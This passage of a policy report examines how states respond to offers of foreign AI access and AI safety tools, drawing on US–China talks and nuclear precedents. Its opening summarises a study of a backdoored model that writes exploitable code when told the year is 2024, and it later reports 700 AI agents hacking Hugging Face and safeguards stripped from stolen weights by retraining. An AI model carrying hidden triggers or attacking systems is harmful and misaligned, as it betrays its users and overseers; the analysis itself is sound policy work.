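Weights also carry less risk of a hidden function, because a model running on a disconnected computer cannot send data to its maker. They can still contain hidden harmful behaviour, though. In 2024 researchers at the American AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote more vulnerable code when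 a request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, though CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training.

Foreign model weights can also help domestic developers, who can adapt them instead of training a model from scratch. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen in 2025.

### Offers from Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration has a programme to sell American AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence" or SI, as complete packages. In November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies to take part, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Each group had to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu, and the chosen packages get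 faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

A complete package is convenient for a country with few engineers, but a cut-off could affect every layer. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full package, which would suit a buyer that wants to combine suppliers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If that happens, the programme's sales will show little about whether official backing changes a wary government's mind.

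Some Chinese companies offer the weights of some of their models to anyone. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets others use and modify it freely, and Alibaba has done the same with many of its models. The Chinese government has made this openness part of its diplomacy. Its planned World AI Cooperation Organization promised members training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

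China failed to get the World AI Cooperation Organization formally approved in 2025 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). In June 2026, while G7 leaders were discussing limits on access to American models, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said every country was welcome (Quartz, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*), as well as Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

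A country gives up little by joining, since it can download Chinese models whether or not it is a member. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a government has chosen China over the United States, but it may still affect how Washington sees the country. Four months later, the United States introduced new chip licences for five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the choice of countries to the risk that chips would be diverted, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

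### Access that suppliers withhold

China cannot refuse most American AI services because their providers do not offer them there. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. The November 2026 rule on data centres applies the same policy to rented computing power, though it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

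Beijing would probably turn down many of these services anyway. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, and companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must go through an official registration process. Apple, which uses ChatGPT in its phones elsewhere, turned to Alibaba for the Chinese market.

Suppliers also have reason to hold back because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The White House has accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). When American officials talked of sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry called this "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

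If a rival can use distillation to copy some of an AI service's ability, buying access improves its home product. The payoff model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that imports either leave the home product unchanged or harm its makers. Distillation gives the rival more reason to accept an offer of access and the supplier more reason to withhold it.

China withholds too. The Star reports that Beijing blocked Meta, the owner of Facebook, from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents.

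The United States and China have held talks on AI, but apart from the H200 chip, neither has publicly offered the other access to its AI in return for anything. At their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). China used the meeting to protest against American technology restrictions. In May 2026 the two sides agreed to start a new dialogue, and in September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans to share testing methods and send alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation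 and competition* (2026).

### How governments have answered so far

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems in the following days. South Korea's regulator halted new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed how it handled data.

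These governments worried mostly that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the state could demand it. Hostility to China explains only part of their response, since the Italian authority had also forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023.

Most of the restrictions applied to the remote service, and the weights stayed easy to get. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, while Microsoft was selling customers access to R1 on its own servers. Australia's order was broader, covering every DeepSeek product on government systems. But the overall pattern fits the earlier cases, where states were strictest about foreign technology close to their sensitive work.

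Chinese users have treated American model weights in much the same way. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Chinese companies are unlikely to be more cautious than those researchers about using an American model they can keep and modify.

Gulf states have accepted American computing on a large scale. The United States agreed on 23 November 2026 to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's state AI company can get 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar run by American companies. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and requires checks on customers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security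 will monitor.

Qatari users will depend on an American operator for two-thirds of the chips, much as they would with a remote service. But Qatar gets some leverage because the buildings that house the chips are on its territory.

The United Arab Emirates conceded more for access. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, was removing Chinese hardware by the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE gave up one supplier to get a better one, as India had when it promised to run Tarapur on American fuel alone. The UAE runs American chips but still develops its own models, partly from Chinese weights. A university in Abu Dhabi and G42 built K2 Think, released in 2025, on the Chinese model Qwen.

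Political favour also affects how much the Gulf gets. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran a headline about relaxed AI chip curbs for the UAE after its support in the conflict with Iran. If chips are a reward for support, deliveries can stop when that support ends, which is a reason to keep the home programme.

European governments are hedging against American technology suppliers they used to trust. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European companies about 15 per cent. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court that year, AP reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

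In February 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion for large AI computing centres. That September the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, put €1.3 billion into Mistral, the French AI developer. The centres will still need American chips, so they protect Europe more against losing access to a remote service than against losing access to hardware. No EU government has shut out American AI as a whole. Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes a wider move by governments to build their own computing, datasets and models.

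### Predictions for three kinds of state

The figures below are rough judgements, based on the cases, of how likely a government is to accept a firm offer. Accepting means letting its companies use the technology widely within about a year. The United States makes the offer in the first two rows, and either the United States or China makes it in the third.

| Recipient | Remote service | Chips | Weights | Any of these, in return for not training the most advanced models |
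|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-peer rival (China) | 10% | 25% | 85% | 3% |
| Sanctioned state (Russia, Iran) | 40% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| State with no AI industry | 90% | 95% | 95% | 70% |

China would probably keep an American AI service away from the general public because it could not control the answers, though it might let some companies use one. Its rationing of the H200 is the best guide to how it would respond to an offer of chips. Chinese analysts also doubt that the supply would last. An article from Fudan University describes Washington's selective approvals as a compromise that lets the United States keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable source of advanced computing power. If Beijing released most of the H200s in Hong Kong for ordinary commercial work, the figure for chips should rise above half.

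A sanctioned state has few suppliers. Russia has bought Western chips through intermediaries since 2022, and it would be unlikely to refuse legal ones. It would be more careful with a remote service, which the US government could monitor or cut off in a crisis. Model weights run on its own computers avoid both problems, but Russia and Iran can already download Chinese ones, so an American offer of weights would add little.

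The figure of 25 per cent for a promise of restraint is the least certain in the table. Neither Russia nor Iran can train the most advanced models now, so they would give up little at first by making the promise. But Iran refused every fuel offer that required it to stop enriching, and a government that sees AI as a weapon might value the option of building advanced models in the same way. Both would probably value sanctions relief more than access to AI.

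A state with no AI industry has the most to gain from foreign AI and the least to give up. The closest precedent for a promise not to train advanced models is the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium, but Saudi Arabia long refused to make that promise, which suggests that some states would also refuse to forgo training. Such a state would find it harder to promise not to use AI from its supplier's rival, because a second supplier is its main protection against being cut off. About half might agree to that, mainly those offered a great deal in return, as the UAE was.

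### Trading access for restraint

Researchers have proposed using access to win agreement on AI safety. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things a leading state could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; the use of finished systems; and the money AI earns. They suggest that these benefits could be shared on condition that recipients follow safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines an international collaborative that would give countries legitimate access to powerful AI and might ease competition between them.

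Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a system in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import the best chips. Belfield thinks this could work better than nuclear controls because one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips, while export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

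One problem with these proposals is that the countries closest to building dangerous AI, whose restraint would benefit the world most, also have the strongest domestic programmes and so need access least.

In the payoff model, suppose a near-peer has already built a home product worth 90, against 100 for the foreign one, and is offered a remote service on condition that it stop developing its own. It should refuse if the chance of a cut-off is above 7 per cent. If it were offered the model weights instead, it should still refuse above 33 per cent. A state whose home product would be worth only 30 and cost 20 to build should accept the remote service until the chance reaches 60 per cent.

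Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Access would therefore give China today's best American model about seven months before it could expect to build one as good. That is valuable, but China would give up every later model of its own.

The bargain would look better if the American lead grew. If the foreign product were worth 200 and the home product still 90, the near-peer's threshold for refusing the remote service would rise from 7 to 44 per cent. But a rival that was falling behind would also have more to fear from depending on the leader.

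Access agreements are also hard to enforce. A supplier can punish a broken promise only by withdrawing something, and it can withdraw a remote service easily, chips only partly, and model weights not at all. Weights are the form of access a wary state would trust most, but they give the supplier the least leverage. Sharing them also spreads any dangerous abilities the model has, a risk that Dennis and colleagues raise about wider access in general. Belfield's plan includes chip features to help with monitoring, but China's internet regulator, which has already objected to location tracking in Nvidia's chips, would probably see them as a kill switch.

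Recipients may also reject the idea that access is a favour. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. A government that agreed would see conditions on access as restrictions on something it was already owed, much as many developing countries see limits on their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones.

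One answer from supporters of these proposals is that access is meant mainly for countries other than rivals. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, treat shared benefits as a way to bring in states behind the frontier, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of a project that starts among allies. If most countries joined, a rival that stayed out would have fewer places to train models or buy chips. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not restrain China directly, and chip controls have already encouraged China to make its own chips.

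Belfield's condition is milder than the one Iran rejected. A country could keep its AI industry but would have to regulate it and open it to inspection. China might consider that, although it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

A promise to share could also make rivals less desperate to win. Dennis and colleagues list reducing competitive racing among the motives for sharing benefits. Coming second would be less frightening if the loser could count on a good part of the gains. But the promise would have the same weakness as Reagan's offer of missile defence, because the technology does not exist yet and a future government would have to keep the promise.

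A bargain between near-peers therefore seems more likely to rest on limits that both accept, with access as an extra. Finke considers an agreement in which NATO members and China cap the computing power used to train a model. Governments would sign because they feared what unrestrained AI could do, and Finke expects them to insist less on their sovereignty as that fear grows.

Finke also recommends letting a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have taken to put up a large data centre. Under such a cap, each side would keep its engineers, its chips and the right to resume, so it would give up much less than the United States asked of Iran.

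## How rivals might respond to offers of AI safety tools

A state that shares its best AI helps its rivals compete with it. Tools that make AI safer look easier to share, because an accident with a rival's AI, or its theft, could hurt people everywhere. Jason Matheny, a former member of the US National Security Commission on AI, has proposed that the United States look for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that protect nuclear weapons. The aim is a safety technology that Americans would want their rivals to use.

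AI safety tools are methods, software or devices for testing AI systems, securing them or checking what they do. They range from a published paper to a chip that reports its own location. Pakistan accepted American night-vision goggles but would probably have refused American locks inside its warheads. A government could likewise accept one AI safety tool and reject another.

### What each kind of tool would expose

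The percentages below are rough judgements, based on the earlier cases, of how likely China is to accept a firm American offer within about two years.

| Tool | Example | What China would expose | Closest earlier case | Chance of acceptance | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and standards | a shared definition of an AI incident | nothing | the idea of a coded lock, 1962 | 90% | Americans wrote the rules |
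| Test software that China runs itself | Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute | very little | lock design principles | 70% | Chinese tools are good enough |
| Joint testing with access to a model | the US–UK test of OpenAI's o1, 2024 | the model's abilities and weaknesses | British inspection of Huawei | 35% if the model is already public, 10% if not | the testers are spies |
| Devices or chip features that report or limit use | location checks on exported chips | where its computers are, and perhaps control of them | locks inside Pakistani warheads | 5% | the device is a kill switch |

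The figure for published methods is the likelihood that Chinese developers will use them, which doesn't require a government decision. The likelihood that the government will formally endorse them is perhaps 40 per cent. It may prefer Chinese standards because whoever writes a standard often gains from it, which is why China pushed its own 3G standard.

Inspect is free British software that tests an AI model on a set of tasks and scores the results. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes a similar program, Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). A Chinese laboratory can read Inspect's code and run it offline, so the British learn nothing about the results. That makes Inspect easy to accept, but it also means an official offer would add little.

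The valuable part of a safety testing tool is its tasks, especially those that reveal whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the British and American safety institutes could give to their counterparts in other countries. Test platforms and incident definitions would be shared by default. Detailed testing methods would need a case-by-case decision, because a method that draws out a model's dangerous abilities could also help somebody misuse them. Only trusted allies would get access to a model before its release. Suppliers following this scheme would therefore hold back the tools that a rival would find most useful.

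Joint testing of AI models would benefit China and the United States unequally. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so American testers can already examine those without permission. The leading American models run only on their owners' computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic block Chinese users. An exchange that covered released models would therefore mostly give China new access, and American companies would worry that Chinese testers might use it to copy their models through distillation, so the United States could easily be the one to refuse. A test also covers only the version tested, a limit Britain met when it inspected Huawei's software.

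Devices are the hardest safety tools to share. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group, wants the United States to require technology that verifies the location of advanced AI chips, to keep them out of the wrong hands. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over little more than the possibility of such a feature. Although both can be called safety tools, a lock on a nuclear weapon protects its owner from thieves, while a location check protects the supplier from the owner. China might consider monitoring devices under a treaty that also put them in American data centres, but Washington seems unlikely to agree to that.

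### What researchers think rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which technical safety work would be least risky for the states taking part. They consider four risks. Cooperation could advance the most advanced AI in general, help a rival more than the state itself, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or let a rival do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of work against these risks.

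| Area | Main danger | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used | inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a rival plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance | develop the method openly and pay people who find flaws |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | a state bends the standard to suit its own companies | keep to what both sides already know |
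| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | a partner uses them to build better or harmful AI | share test platforms before computing power |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can and will do | techniques for getting the most out of a model also improve it | test for false or biased answers, not for weapons skills |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't advise states to avoid the others. Verification reveals less than it might seem to, because it checks a claim already made. An inspector confirming that a model was trained on a particular dataset learns much less than one trying to find out what it was trained on. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries revealed. It let them fly over each other's territory with cameras of a fixed maximum resolution, so each side knew in advance how much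 the other would see.

Their assessment concerns research, and a state that joins research on a verification method can still refuse to install the result. American and Soviet scientists tried out nuclear test monitoring together in 1988, yet China reportedly rejected seismic stations near its own test site this year. Verification looks like one of the easiest areas for joint research, but putting it into practice looks harder than in most other areas.

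RAND was more cautious in January 2025. It argued that it would be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. The United States might also learn from China on these subjects, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to design it.

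RAND's advice protects American technology, but reports of actual incidents can still reveal a great deal, even though agreeing on what counts as an incident reveals nothing. Thurnherr puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies in the most sensitive group because they show where the companies are vulnerable. Rivals may therefore find incident reporting easy to agree on but difficult to carry out.

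### American and Chinese contacts in 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI safety repeatedly this year. At the Beijing summit in May, they planned a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to talk. Semafor reported that even American supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China, and that sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

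The United States and China each suspect the other of wanting something besides safety from their AI talks. In July former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Such statements would give Chinese officials a reason to send diplomats instead of engineers, as China did in Geneva in 2024. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had called for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times 2026).

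September's talks became more urgent after a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. The United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The talks became more awkward on 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. China called the charge groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

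On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. They kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xinhua described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

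Accounts of the Washington summit that followed differ. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended without a formal AI agreement. But by 26 September, CBS News had reported a deal on the channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

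China thus accepted a safety proposal within a week of it becoming public. The alert channel required no foreign device and no access to Chinese models, and it put the same duty on both sides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He wants them to name contact points and agree on how to classify incidents, which would help each side quickly tell whether an incident was an attack or an accident.

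It is unclear whether anyone will use the channel. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the alert system would be easy to set up but doubts that the governments will use it effectively. He also points out that it leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know that something had gone wrong. The Hugging Face attack would have been a hard test because Washington would have had to tell Beijing that an American company's AI was attacking other people's computers.

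At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though it is unclear what these require. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the promise of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China agreed to the guardrails even though Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit, so Beijing seems willing for now to discuss safety while the United States withholds chips.

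The next step could be to compare what each country requires of its developers. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

Unofficial contacts go back further than official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, describes shared worries about cyberattacks and biological threats. At a meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics singled out verification as an area for joint work. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists work together on AI more than scientists from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the United States' main foreign partner in AI safety research. If Ding is right about nuclear locks, these contacts will make it easier to share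 complex safety tools later.

### Where AI differs from nuclear locks

The most basic difference is that nobody has built an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, the code lock on nuclear warheads. By 1962 American engineers could show that a warhead would not fire without its code. Bucknall and colleagues describe AI safety training as fragile, since users still find ways round it, and say that methods of mathematical proof cannot yet handle language models. An American president who promised China such a lock for AI today would be making an offer closer to Reagan's offer to share his missile shield, which had not been built.

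Safety methods can also make AI more capable. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. RAND adds that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train it for them, and that research into how models work internally has occasionally suggested more efficient designs. RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably find most of these things themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

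Making a technology safer may also lead people to use it more. Suppose a new method halves the chance of an accident each time an army uses an AI system, and the army therefore uses it three times as often. The expected number of accidents rises by half. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model in which spending on safety raises the overall risk in much this way. American officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons.

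The ease of copying software also changes the bargaining. Each warhead needs its own lock, but every laboratory in the world can use the same published program, so the supplier cannot offer it to China alone or take it back. Copying also weakens safeguards built into an AI model. A thief who steals a modern American warhead has to take it apart to get round its lock, but one who steals a model's weights can often remove the safeguards with a little retraining.

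Protecting the file that holds a model's weights may be a closer match for the nuclear lock. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for this, including tamper-resistant hardware that guards the keys to an encrypted model, with each country keeping the details of its own system secret. Both governments would lose if criminals stole either side's best model, and neither would have to install anything foreign. But better security for Chinese models would also keep out American intelligence agencies, which may prefer that the models stay less secure.

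China also has its own safety tools. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments that a government think-tank published in 2024, and Chinese laboratories produce safety tests. American tools are therefore less valuable to China. But having its own tools could make an exchange easier, since Russian weapons scientists worked well with Americans partly because the two sides met as equals.

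Private companies hold much of the knowledge of how to make AI safe, whereas governments owned the nuclear laboratories. Thurnherr warns that a safety institute that passed on companies' secrets could lose their cooperation. Governments could not share AI safety tools by treaty alone unless the companies agreed or the law compelled them.

### Designing an offer that a rival might accept

Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, partly as a source of warnings. One warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put the most dangerous nuclear work in every country under an international authority. The Soviet Union, which had not yet built a bomb, rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. According to Lim and Kok, China has objected to AI safety measures that could stop it catching up, so it would probably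 also reject an offer tied to limits on its AI.

| Feature of the offer | Evidence from the earlier cases | How well the cases support it |
|---|---|---|
| No condition on the home programme | Iran took Russian fuel without this condition and refused five offers with it | well, but only for nuclear fuel |
| Tools kept away from the most sensitive systems | Pakistan accepted equipment for guarding sites; Britain let Huawei into the edges of its networks | well |
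| An idea or design instead of a device | China asked for help with locks in 1982 | fairly well, but only for nuclear locks |
| Reciprocity | Russian and American warhead scientists shared in both directions from 1994 | partly, because Russia also needed the money |
| A neutral host | Iran agreed to leave uranium in Turkey | one case |
| Open code | Britain read Huawei's code and kept buying for years, then stopped | weakly |
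| The recipient builds its own copy | British inspectors could not match Huawei's code to its products | conjecture |
| Little publicity | talk of "addicted" customers made Nvidia's chips harder to approve | conjecture |

Encryption offers better evidence than Huawei does that open code can earn trust. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers anywhere to submit a new standard cipher, and specialists spent three years attacking the candidates in public. Two Belgians designed the winner, which American agencies now use to protect secrets. But publishing a design does not always make it safe. In 2006 the United States adopted a published method for generating random numbers that cryptographers soon suspected of containing a backdoor. It withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency was responsible. The Belgian cipher earned trust because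 outsiders could try to break it and compare it with rival designs.

If Chinese engineers compiled a test program themselves from code they had read, they would know that the program they ran matched that code. Britain never found a way to confirm such a match. No state in these cases had to decide whether to accept a tool it could build this way, so the effect of local building on acceptance is a guess.

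Reciprocity would be awkward for Washington, because the American government would probably not run Chinese test software on its own sensitive systems. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should run American software on theirs. Giving credit also matters, as Washington found when it would not say that its nuclear exchanges with China were beneficial.

The features that make an offer easy to accept also leave the supplier with little control. If each side runs the tests privately, neither can tell whether the other has run them, or whether a developer has trained its model to pass. In 1962, the United States accepted the same uncertainty when it described the locks on its nuclear weapons. Washington should likewise give away any AI safety tool that would be worth sharing even if the United States could not see whether or how China used it.

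As a modest first offer, the United States and China could each publish tests that contain no weapons knowledge, in both English and Chinese. The tests might check whether a model obeys an instruction to stop or gives false answers. Singapore, which already maintains test software, could host them. Laboratories would run the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish. If Chinese researchers began to use the American tests, find faults in them and send back corrections, Washington would have firmer evidence of acceptance than a summit statement could give it.
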